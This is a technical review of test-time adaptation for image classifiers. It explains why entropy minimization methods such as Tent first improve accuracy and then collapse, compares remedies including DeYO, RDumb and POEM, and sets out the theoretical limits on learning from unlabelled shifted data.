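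*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a modern counterpart to test-time normalization. It keeps a running average of the embeddings of the new pictures and subtracts it from each embedding before the final layer. Under certain assumptions about how networks behave late in training, embeddings of clean pictures average to zero, so the average on corrupted pictures measures the shift. On a ViT-Base, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2% after 64 pictures, without changing any weights. After 512 pictures, NEO beat all seven methods it was compared with, including Tent, on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The small number of pictures favours NEO, since methods that learn by gradient steps have little time to improve.

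### Models that match pictures with text

For CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, Tent makes little difference. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* gives these accuracies:

| Method | Natural shifts | Specialised subjects | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
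| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |

The specialised subjects include car models, flowers and satellite images. TPS makes small changes to the embeddings of the class names, and OnZeta uses the model's earlier predictions to estimate how common each class is. Changing the normalization layers helps mainly with corruptions, which alter the low-level features that these layers rescale.

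A popular approach for CLIP works on one picture at a time. It makes 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the picture, keeps the copies whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and averages those predictions. Some methods then take a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the effect of each stage on ImageNet-A. Choosing the copies raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points and the way of combining them added 2.1, while the gradient step changed accuracy by −0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. One reason is that the selected copies are the most confident ones, and the entropy gradient is close to zero when a prediction is almost certain.

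More steps can still help. In the CLIP comparison, one such method's accuracy rose from 52.0% after one step to 56.1% after 20, using about 15 times as much computation. But these methods normally restore the original model after every picture. When the updates carried over from picture to picture instead, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and ended near 3%.

Entropy is also less useful for choosing copies when the averaged answer is wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at pictures where the averaged answer was wrong but at least one copy gave the right one, which made up 49% to 73% of all errors. On these pictures, entropy ranked right copies above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.503, no better than chance. Choosing copies by entropy gave the right answer on 20% of them, compared with 17% for choosing at random and 84% for choosing with the true labels.

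They got better results by combining entropy with how much of the original picture each copy showed, which the program can calculate because it made the crop. The combined rule beat entropy alone on 14 of 15 datasets, although they had used labels to tune the combined rule and not the entropy rule.

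## Why entropy minimization first helps and then harms

If entropy minimization worked because confident answers are more often right, most of the gain should come from pictures the model already classifies correctly. Press and colleagues tested this by removing those pictures.

In one experiment, researchers used Tent to adapt a network to ImageNet pictures with medium Gaussian noise, which raised its accuracy on held-out noisy pictures by 12.38 points. They then removed from the adaptation set every picture that the original network had classified correctly, 45% of the total. Accuracy still rose by 10.50 points, 85% of the earlier gain. When they removed every picture whose true label was among the network's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.88 points.

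The model was also more confident about the pictures it classified correctly. Their average entropy was 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, which implies about 3.65 for the misclassified pictures. In a separate test, Press and colleagues removed low-entropy pictures regardless of whether the model had classified them correctly, and found that they could remove many with little effect on the gain. Confident correct answers contribute to the gain, but they can't be its main source, because most of it remains without them.

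Making the network more certain of a wrong answer can improve its answers on other pictures, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose noise weakens a feature that responds to pointed ears, and the network labels a noisy fox "dog". Strengthening the feature might only make the network more certain of "dog" for this picture. But it also strengthens the feature in every other noisy picture with pointed ears, and the network may then label some of those correctly.

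### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Press and colleagues attribute both the gain and the later failure to changes in the embeddings. They divide a run of Tent into two phases at the point where accuracy peaks. Before the peak, the embeddings of the new pictures form tighter clusters that stay close to the average embeddings of the classes in clean data. After it, the clusters drift away from those averages. Tent doesn't change the final layer, so the boundaries between labels stay fixed, and a tight cluster that drifts across one gets a confident wrong label.

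To measure this, they took pictures from 16 broad classes and sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each picture, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A picture with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, and if its cluster tightens until a = 1, it scores 0.8. The other measure, shift distance, pairs each cluster centre with the average embedding of one class of clean pictures, choosing the pairs that make the total distance as small as possible, and then averages the distances.

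Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three datasets of corrupted images. The silhouette score rose in both phases in more than 98% of cases. In the first phase, its rise correlated with the gain in accuracy (0.70). Shift distance changed little in the first phase but grew in the second, and its growth correlated negatively with the change in accuracy (−0.79).

These correlations show why it is hard to tell when to stop adapting a model, though they don't prove that drift causes the failure. Clusters tighten whether accuracy is rising or falling, and entropy keeps falling too because the updates push it down. Shift distance does distinguish the phases, but computing it requires clean data, which is no longer available during adaptation.

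Entropy minimization resembles expectation-maximization, a clustering method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres to fit them. Classifying a batch is like assigning the points, and updating the weights is like moving the centres. But each update also moves the embeddings, whereas the points in ordinary clustering stay fixed. Press and colleagues simulated clustering with points that could move. The points settled into the right clusters when the starting centres were well placed. When the centres were shifted, the clusters looked good at first but ended up mixing points from different classes.

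The second phase doesn't always arrive. On CIFAR-10, Tent had not lost accuracy even after 100 million pictures.

### Merged clusters and skewed predictions

In some cases the problem exists before the first update. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shift can push the clusters of different classes together. Part of one class then lies on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and the model predicts some labels too often, which the paper calls prediction bias. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 with group normalization predicted one particular label before and after entropy minimization. The tissue classifier had been trained on images from a different hospital.

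| New data | Label | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, medium noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, heaviest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The last row suggests why Tent so often fails in fog. Before any update, the network labelled a quarter of the foggy pictures "geyser", perhaps because fog looks like steam. Entropy minimization then spread that label to almost all of them.

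A small invented example shows how the bias grows. Ten pictures have two possible labels, and an update can only add the same amount to all ten logits. Seven pictures have a logit of 1 and three have a logit of −1. By the formula z p(1 − p), each picture pushes the logits by about 0.20 towards its current label, so the average push is (7 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.20)/10 = 0.08 towards the majority label. Once the logits have risen by 1, to 2 and 0, the three minority pictures contribute nothing, and the average push is 0.15. The next step gives all ten pictures the same label. If five pictures had started with each label, the pushes would have cancelled out.

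A real network can also move clusters apart, which may have happened with hospital 4, where the bias shrank. Nielen and colleagues call prediction bias the root cause of collapse, but four cases are too few to establish how much bias leads to collapse. Bias alone also doesn't explain the slow drift that Press and colleagues measured.

Their remedy divides each picture's entropy by K · P(label), where K is the number of classes and P(label) is how often the model has recently predicted that picture's label. In the example, the seven majority pictures each get a weight of 1/(2 × 0.7) = 0.71 and the other three each get 1/(2 × 0.3) = 1.67, so the pushes cancel exactly. P(label) is a running average over batches because a single batch of 64 pictures can't contain most of 1,000 classes.

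Nielen and colleagues tested this on four collections of medical images, using balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Tent raised a ResNet's balanced accuracy by 0.8 points on average, and the reweighted version raised it by 4.2 points. On tissue images from five hospitals, balanced accuracy was 87.4% before adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with reweighting. With Tent, it fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on many pairs of hospitals, but this didn't happen on any pair with reweighting. On the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, accuracy was 31.4% before adaptation, 32.2% with Tent and 49.7% with reweighting.

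Reweighting adds outside information, the assumption that every class should count equally. This suits the hospital data, where about half the images show tumours. But when ImageNet-C images arrived in batches dominated by one class, a Vision Transformer reached 53.0% accuracy with Tent and only 42.2% with reweighting. A slower running average, which combines more batches, raised the reweighting result to 56.2%.

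Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, studied the same failure in models that match pictures with text. Corruption makes these models' picture embeddings more alike, so the label whose text lies closest to their common direction gains pictures. They prove that if every picture in a batch has the same top label, the average probability of that label is at least e^(−H), where H is the batch's average entropy. The argument takes three steps:

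1. A picture's entropy is a weighted average of −log p over the labels.
2. The top label has the smallest −log p, so the entropy is at least −log p_top, which means that p_top ≥ e^(−entropy).
3. The function e^(−x) is convex, so the inequality still holds after averaging over the batch.

The shared label must have an average probability of at least 0.37 when the average entropy is 1, and at least 0.90 when it is 0.1. Assuming a shared label is extreme, since even in the heaviest fog only a quarter of the pictures were labeled "geyser" at the start. The proof therefore describes the last stage of collapse better than its beginning.

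Kang and Guo add a penalty to the entropy loss that grows as the batch's average prediction moves away from a reference class distribution π:

loss = average entropy + λ · KL(average prediction ‖ π)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The method estimates π from the first batches, before any update. It uses only the order in which the model ranks the classes, because corruption distorts the probabilities more than the ranks. The top class counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The method then moves the estimate part of the way towards equal class proportions, and sets λ so that the two terms have equal influence. Across seven models and three benchmarks, it was the most accurate in 20 of 21 combinations, by up to 6.5 points.

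Estimating the class mix from the new pictures avoids assuming that the classes are exactly balanced, but it only partly solves the problem. A stream full of real geysers can produce the same skewed predictions as a stream of foggy pictures that the model misclassifies as geysers. Telling the two apart requires some prior idea of how common the classes are.

### Confident mistakes

A common way to make entropy minimization safer is to train only on low-entropy predictions. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* describes a case where this selects the wrong pictures, using Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, the background usually matches the bird. In the group of test pictures that the model classified worst, it was least accurate on the quarter with the lowest entropy. The background made the model confident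 even when it didn't match the bird, and those confident predictions were wrong.

The remedy, DeYO, checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the picture into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffles the pieces and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. If "waterbird" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the answer depended on the bird's shape, and if it stays near 0.9, the answer probably came from the water. DeYO trains only on pictures with low entropy and a large drop, and gives more weight to those that pass both tests most clearly.

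On the worst group of Waterbirds, accuracy was 64.9% before adaptation, 54.1% with Tent and 73.9% with DeYO. On a set of coloured digits whose colours are misleading, worst-group accuracy fell from 20.1% to 9.8% with Tent and rose to 67.4% with DeYO. DeYO's advantage is smaller on ordinary corruptions. For a ResNet-50 with batch normalization on ImageNet-C, Tent reached 43.1% and DeYO 48.6%. EATA, which filters inputs by entropy and by similarity to earlier predictions, reached 47.8%.

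DeYO relies on the assumption that shape determines the label, which is reasonable for birds but less so for tissue, where texture can matter more. In Nielen and colleagues' tests, DeYO raised a ResNet's balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 92.7% on the images from five hospitals, but lowered it from 86.6% to 76.1% on tumours from different organs.

Filtering out mistakes helps, yet Press and colleagues got most of the gain from mistakes alone. DeYO's filter also lets many mistakes through. In the heaviest Gaussian noise, it kept 4,966 of 50,000 pictures, and the original model was right on only 49.1% of those, compared with 33.5% of the pictures that passed the entropy test alone. The explanation may be that mistakes scattered over many labels largely cancel out in a shared update, while mistakes that all point to "geyser", or to whatever label matches the background, add up, though none of these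 experiments tested that directly.

### Easy classes

Entropy minimization can also favour some classes when there is no misleading background. Ma and colleagues adapted a Vision Transformer to noisy pictures with equally common classes, and its predictions ended up concentrated on classes that were easy for it. They trace this to the entropy formula, which splits into two parts:

H = −Σ pᵢzᵢ + log Σ exp(zᵢ)

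Lowering the first part raises the logits of labels that are already probable, and lowering the second part reduces every logit in proportion to its label's probability. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the first part pushes the top logit up by 0.95 and lowering the second pushes it down by 0.67, which gives the net upward push of 0.28 found earlier.

AdaDEM changes both parts. It divides the push by the overall size of the first part, so that pictures with near-certain answers still have some influence. The downward push uses a running average of the predictions for pictures with the same top label, instead of the picture's own probabilities, so easy classes gain less than hard ones. If the model is usually 95% sure when it answers "geyser", the downward push on that logit is 0.95, which cancels the upward push of 0.95 in the example. For a class where it is usually 40% sure, an upward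 push of 0.55 remains before the division.

For a Vision Transformer reset before each ImageNet-C corruption, Tent reached 53.1% and AdaDEM 61.5%. When the corruptions followed one another without resets, Tent reached 58.6% and AdaDEM 63.2%. For a ResNet-50, Tent and AdaDEM reached 40.0% and 44.8% with resets, and 31.2% and 37.7% without. AdaDEM computes its running average entirely from the model's own predictions, so it assumes nothing about how common the classes are, but it also has no independent way to detect when those predictions are wrong.

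### One picture at a time

In *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View*, Lin, Lai and colleagues (2023) compared running Tent on batches of 20 pictures with running it on single pictures.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.5% | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| Tent, 20 pictures at a time | 78.7% | 16.6% | 39.5% |
| Tent, one picture at a time | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

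With batches of a single picture, accuracy fell to exactly chance level on tasks with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Lin and colleagues explain this with the clustering analogy, in which a cluster centre computed from one point is less stable than one computed from many. To fix this, they add up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights. They also average the predictions for each picture and its mirror image, which assumes that flipping a picture doesn't change its label.

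Part of the damage probably comes from batch normalization, because the means and variances of one picture poorly estimate those of the whole stream. Networks that normalize each picture separately don't have this problem. In the DeYO experiments, single-picture updates with Tent raised a Vision Transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 29.9% to 48.9%, but lowered a ResNet-50 with group normalization from 30.6% to 24.7%. Updates from single pictures can work, but they are less reliable.

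### Long runs and resets

Even methods that do well for a few thousand steps may fail later. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, count a model as collapsed once its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model. Earlier tests were too short to show collapse in several methods, so they built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with runs of 7.5 million images. Each image has two kinds of corruption, and over the run one slowly fades as the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They adjust the mixture to keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 about the same throughout, so any decline comes from the adaptation and not from harder images.

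| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics alone | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recomputing the statistics for each batch never caused collapse on its own, because each batch's statistics replace the last and errors can't build up. Tent uses the same statistics, so its entropy updates must have caused the collapse. ETA filters out uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA also adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. That penalty prevented collapse here, but on CCC-Medium EATA lowered a Vision Transformer's accuracy from 42.0% to 38.5%.

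RDumb is ETA, except that it restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. On CCC-Medium, the resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%, and RDumb reached 50.2% with the Vision Transformer. Each reset ends the run before much drift can build up. RDumb requires a stored copy of the original weights and a suitable interval between resets. Press and colleagues chose the interval using types of noise that they kept out of the test.

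Resetting at a fixed interval has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, that the best interval is unlikely to be the same everywhere, and that the RDumb experiments covered only common corruptions. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. To detect this, they average the logits over a batch, turn the result into probabilities and compute the entropy. If the entropy falls below its recent average, they restore the layers nearest the output, and they restore more layers the further it has fallen. On CCC-Hard, the concentration of predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the loss of accuracy.

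Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard. The figure is presumably relative, since RDumb classifies only 9.6% of those pictures correctly. Their trigger also depends on the class mix, because a real run of similar pictures would also concentrate the predictions on a few classes.

### Matching entropies instead of minimizing them

All of these remedies keep the goal of lower entropy and try to limit the damage. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, replace the goal itself. Their method, POEM, tries to give the new pictures the same distribution of entropies that the original model had on source data:

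1. Before the model goes into use, run it on unlabelled source pictures and store the distribution of their entropies.
2. For each new picture, find u, the share of stored entropies that are lower than the picture's own. Without a shift, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet play money on whether u will be above or below 0.5, and multiply the stake by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The betting variable ε depends only on earlier pictures. If the stake keeps growing, that is evidence of a shift.
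4. Compute a target percentile, Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ½ε)u, and look up the stored entropy at that percentile.
5. Adjust the normalization layers so that the picture's entropy moves towards this target.

Suppose noise has raised the entropies and ε has reached 1. A picture at the 90th percentile multiplies the stake by 1.4 and gets a target at percentile 85.5, so its entropy should fall slightly. If the model has become too confident and ε is −1, a picture at the 10th percentile gets a target at percentile 14.5, so its entropy should rise, whereas entropy minimization always pushes it down. Without a shift, ε stays near zero and the target stays close to the picture's current entropy, so the weights hardly change.

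Bar and colleagues compare entropy minimization with entropy matching on two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1. Entropy minimization moved the decision boundary until the classifier gave every input the same label, even though the inputs had not shifted. Entropy matching left the boundary in place, and when they shifted all inputs by 1, entropy matching restored most or all of the lost accuracy.

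On the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, with updates after every picture, a Vision Transformer's accuracy was 51.7% before adaptation, 62.2% with Tent, 64.1% with EATA and 67.4% with POEM. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-50 with group normalization were 31.4%, 25.5%, 38.6% and 38.9%. Matching doesn't explain all of POEM's gain, because POEM also ignores uncertain pictures, but POEM improved accuracy without this filter too. On clean pictures, all the methods preserved accuracy, but the entropy-minimizing ones tended to worsen calibration, while POEM barely changed it. Over longer runs, POEM did about as well as strong existing methods.

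The stored entropies are outside information, but they take little space and require no labels. They describe how confident the model should be on familiar pictures, and the right level of confidence on damaged ones may differ. If fog hides part of an animal, a well-calibrated model should be less certain, and matching the old entropies would make it overconfident. Bar and colleagues also warn that a change in the class mix can alter the entropies and trigger unnecessary updates.

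## What must be true for a model's own labels to help

Most remedies for collapse add an outside assumption, for example that an object's shape determines its label or that the classes are equally common. Learning from unlabelled pictures always requires some assumption, because the same pictures could have different sets of correct labels.

### Two worlds with the same pictures

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures of roads "safe" or "unsafe", and its accuracy in world A is 100%. World B contains the same pictures, but the correct label of each one is the opposite, so the classifier's accuracy there is 0%.

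The weights and the pictures are the same in both worlds, so every logit, entropy, embedding and gradient is the same too. Any method that uses only these will do the same thing in both. If it changes the labels of 200 pictures, its accuracy is 80% in world A and 20% in world B. However many labels it changes, the two accuracies add up to 100%, so their average is 50%, the same as guessing. Estimates of accuracy have the same problem. An estimate of 90% is 10 points off in world A and 90 points off in world B.

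A million more unlabelled pictures would not help. One true label would, but only because there are just two candidate worlds. If each of the 1,000 pictures could have either label independently of the rest, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate worlds, and a true label for one picture would not help label the others.

Nobody expects fog to make every answer wrong, as it does in World B, but the reason for dismissing that possibility has to come from something other than the unlabelled pictures.

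### What the theorems rule out

Garg and colleagues, who proposed the thresholded-confidence estimator, also proved a general version of this argument. They assume complete knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the target inputs, which no real method has. Even then, one can determine the target accuracy of every possible classifier only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one possible p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input.

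If p(y|x) is known, averaging gives the accuracy of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose two candidates for p(y|x) remain. On each input where they differ, a classifier can choose a label that is less probable under the first candidate than under the second. This classifier is less accurate if the first candidate is true, but the available data are the same either way.

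The theorem rules out a method that works for every classifier and every shift, but not one that works for a known kind of shift. Garg and colleagues show that accuracy can be calculated under label shift, and under covariate shift if the target inputs stay within the range of the source inputs. The difficulty is knowing which of the two shifts has happened.

In an invented example, half of the patients in the source data have a disease. A spot appears on the scans of 90% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier that answers "diseased" whenever there is a spot is right 80% of the time. In the new data, the share of scans with a spot has risen from 60% to 78%. If the change is label shift, 80% of the new patients must have the disease, and the classifier's accuracy is 86%. If it is covariate shift, a spot still means a 75% chance of disease, and the accuracy is about 78%.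 The source data and the unlabelled scans fit both explanations equally well.

Fog is a covariate shift, meaning that it changes the pictures but not the rule for labelling them. An unchanged rule doesn't by itself connect the labels of foggy pictures to those of clear ones, because no foggy picture is identical to a clear one. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The source data are the odd-numbered points, all with the label 0, and the target data are the even-numbered points, all with the label 1. This counts as covariate shift because no point belongs to both sets, so no point's label changes. Any stretch of the line also contains nearly the same share of source points as of target points. Yet a classifier that divides the line at a threshold and fits the source data perfectly is wrong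 on nearly every target point.

Their theorems concern three common assumptions:

1. The source and target inputs are similar, in the sense that any two classifiers of the type considered disagree with each other about equally often on both.
2. Some single classifier of that type does well on both source and target data.
3. The shift is a covariate shift.

Covariate shift plus only one of the other two conditions is not enough. For every learning algorithm, and for any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, there is a task that meets both conditions and on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of a target error rate of 50% or more. The proof uses two labelling rules that agree on all source inputs and disagree on all target inputs, so any classifier's target error rates under the two rules add up to 100%.

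An earlier result shows that a model can adapt to the target data if the training and target inputs are similar and a single classifier does well on both, even if the covariate shift assumption doesn't hold. Unlabelled data can show whether the inputs are similar, but whether a classifier does well on both depends on the target labels.

Training a network to represent source and target inputs alike doesn't avoid the problem. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* constructs a case where a network has matching features across source and target and low source error, but still fails on the target. Unlabelled target examples can still provably help in some settings with stronger assumptions, which Ben-David and Urner describe in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, but the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

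### Gaps between classes

Low-density separation is the assumption that few inputs lie near the true boundary between classes. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, used it in 2004 to justify entropy minimization, in a setting where some of the data have labels. They point out that unlabelled inputs contribute nothing to the ordinary likelihood of a classifier, so learning from them requires an assumed link between where the inputs lie and what their labels are. Their method maximizes

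Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over labelled examples − λ · Σ H(xⱼ) over unlabelled examples

where H is the entropy of the prediction and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled data. Entropy is highest near the decision boundary, so the second term favours a boundary with few inputs around it.

An invented example shows how this works and how it can fail. Five inputs lie at −2 and five at 2, and each group is one class. The classifier computes the logit 2(x − t), so its boundary is at x = t, and t is its only adjustable parameter.

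| Boundary t | Total entropy of the ten predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.45 |

If the boundary starts at 1, lowering the entropy moves it back to the middle of the gap. If it starts at 3, lowering the entropy moves it further from the data, and all ten inputs keep the same label. The entropy there is even lower than in the gap, so you can't tell from low entropy which has happened. In Grandvalet and Bengio's method, labelled examples of both classes stop the boundary from leaving the data. Tent has no labelled examples, so it depends on the boundary starting close enough to the right gap.

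Grandvalet and Bengio cite earlier theory showing that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap, but they don't prove that their own method, entropy minimization, improves accuracy. In their tests on two overlapping 50-dimensional clusters, the average error was 14.9% when the classifier ignored the unlabelled data, 14.1% with entropy minimization and 10.4% when it had all the labels. Entropy minimization helped most when the classes were well separated.

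They also tested a case that violates the assumption, where the true class boundary cuts through the middle of both clusters. A clustering method that treated each cluster as a class got steadily worse as it received more unlabelled data. Entropy minimization did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because they used those labels to choose λ and ended up with a value close to zero. Without labels, they could not have found out that the entropy term should be switched off.

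Real data can have misleading clusters too. On photographs of facial expressions, methods that relied on the nearest pictures got about 63% wrong, compared with 54% for a classifier that used only the labelled pictures. The dataset contains several photographs of each person, and Grandvalet and Bengio suggest that the nearest pictures often showed the same person with a different expression.

### Correct labels that spread to similar inputs

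If wrong pseudo-labels are scattered among right ones, similar pictures with the right label can outvote them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call two pictures neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or slight noise, can make them coincide. A class has the expansion property with factor c if, for every sufficiently small set V of its pictures,

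P(V and its neighbours) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1)

where P is the probability within that class. With c = 5, any set that makes up 2% of the class has a neighbourhood that makes up at least 10% of it. The theorem also requires separation, meaning that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. Let μ be the share of pictures whose true class changes under one of these small changes.

The new classifier has to match the pseudo-labels as far as possible while giving the same answer to a picture and its slightly changed versions. If c is greater than 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, the theorem states that

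new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

Here c can't exceed 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. If 12% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, c is 5 and μ is 0.1%, the new error is at most 6.25%.

A simplified case shows the idea of the proof. A class has 1,000 pictures, of which 100 have wrong pseudo-labels. With c = 5, these 100 and their neighbours number at least 500, so at least 400 neighbours have correct pseudo-labels. If the new classifier repeats all 100 mistakes and gives neighbours the same label, it must also get those 400 wrong, so it disagrees with at least 400 pseudo-labels. A classifier that corrects the 100 mistakes and gets the rest right disagrees with only 100, so it fits the pseudo-labels better.

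The argument fails if the mislabelled inputs have no correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose a network labels every fox in snow "dog", and no available picture falls between foxes in snow and other foxes. The foxes in snow then have only one another as neighbours, and all have the same wrong label. Mistakes caused by a shared background, as in the Waterbirds dataset, may be like this.

The theorem also requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels be wrong, which excludes many cases where adaptation works. For example, Tent helped in Press and colleagues' experiment with noisy pictures, where more than half of the model's original answers were wrong. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Tent doesn't include the consistency requirement, so the theorem can't fully explain Tent's gains.

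Later work adapts the theorem to other settings. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) uses expansion between the correctly and wrongly labelled examples of a class to bound the error of a model trained on a weaker model's labels. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem to cases where errors count more for some classes than for others.

### Shifts in small steps

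A model that would fail on the final data may succeed if it adapts to the shift in small steps. In gradual self-training, the model labels a batch of slightly shifted data, a new model learns from those labels, and the new model labels the next batch. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved the first useful bound on this method's error in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*.

They consider linear classifiers with two equally stable class frequencies and a margin γ, which is the distance that training tries to keep between the boundary and the data. The shift is gradual if, within each class, no input has to move further than ρ from one batch to the next, and ρ is smaller than γ. The loss counts a wrong answer as 1, a right answer outside the margin as 0, and a right answer inside the margin as something in between. For each step,

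new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ/γ) · old loss + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this type could reach on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks as the batch grows.

When the old classifier makes no mistakes, every input starts at least γ from the boundary and moves by less than γ, so it stays on the right side and gets the right pseudo-label. Training on these labels restores the distance of γ between the boundary and the data, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.

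When the old classifier does make mistakes, they can multiply. Kumar and colleagues' bound after T steps contains the factor β^(T+1), with β = 2/(1 − ρ/γ). If each step covers half the margin, β is 4. Ignoring sampling error, a starting loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 25.6% after three steps. After four steps, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. They also constructed a case where the loss itself grows exponentially, doubling every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. They concluded that slower growth would require further assumptions or a different algorithm. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) reports that later work reduced the bound's growth from exponential to linear.

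Results in experiments were better than the bound guarantees. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. They also trained a network to tell male from female students in school portraits from 1905 to 1935, and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973.

| Training | Accuracy, rotated digits | Accuracy, portraits |
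|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The order of the data matters, since self-training on the same digits all at once gained only six points. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), which used a different adaptation method, found that a single intermediate set of digits, rotated about halfway to the target, gave the best results, and that going directly to the target did worse.

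Self-training also needs some penalty or constraint. A model's predictions already match its own pseudo-labels, so it can fit them without changing. Training on its own probabilities instead of definite labels has the same problem, because its current predictions already fit those as well as possible. In a related test on the digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy, but only 45.8% without regularization (techniques that limit how closely a network fits its data) and 44.1% with probabilities as labels.

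A slow change in the overall mix of inputs may not help if the individual inputs change abruptly. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the same source and target digits but made each intermediate batch by replacing another 5% of the nearly upright digits with strongly rotated ones. Each batch was much like the previous one overall, but the new digits were rotated about 55 degrees further than those they replaced. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as for adapting directly to the target. Even smooth change isn't always enough, since Tent collapsed in the long CCC runs, where one corruption slowly gave way to another.

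Errors don't have to build up. Kumar and colleagues also studied two classes that follow round normal distributions, with unlimited unlabelled data. In this case, a classifier that starts close to the best possible one becomes the best possible one at every step, provided the centres of the classes stay further apart than they move in a step. Otherwise the inputs would look the same whether the classes had stayed where they were or swapped places, which is the two-worlds problem again.

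### When to leave the model alone

A method that usually helps may still be worse than no update, so it would be useful to predict from unlabelled data when to apply it. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that this decision also has a two-worlds problem. They construct two worlds with the same distribution of inputs. Adaptation lowers the error rate from 56.25% to 25% in one and raises it from 21% to 52.75% in the other. If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule that chooses from unlabelled inputs has an average error rate at least 15.6 points higher than the right choice would give.

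They also calculate when adaptation pays off in a simple model. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred on −μ and μ with standard deviation σ, and all inputs then shift by δ. The original classifier keeps its boundary at zero, while the adapted one moves it to the average of n new inputs. Adapting removes the shift but adds random error from the average, so it helps only if δ exceeds a critical size of approximately

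√(μ² + σ²) / √n

For μ = 2 and σ = 1, this is about 0.22 with 100 inputs and 0.45 with 25. The same trade-off may partly explain why Guha Majumdar and Saha found that adaptation mostly did harm on mild corruptions.

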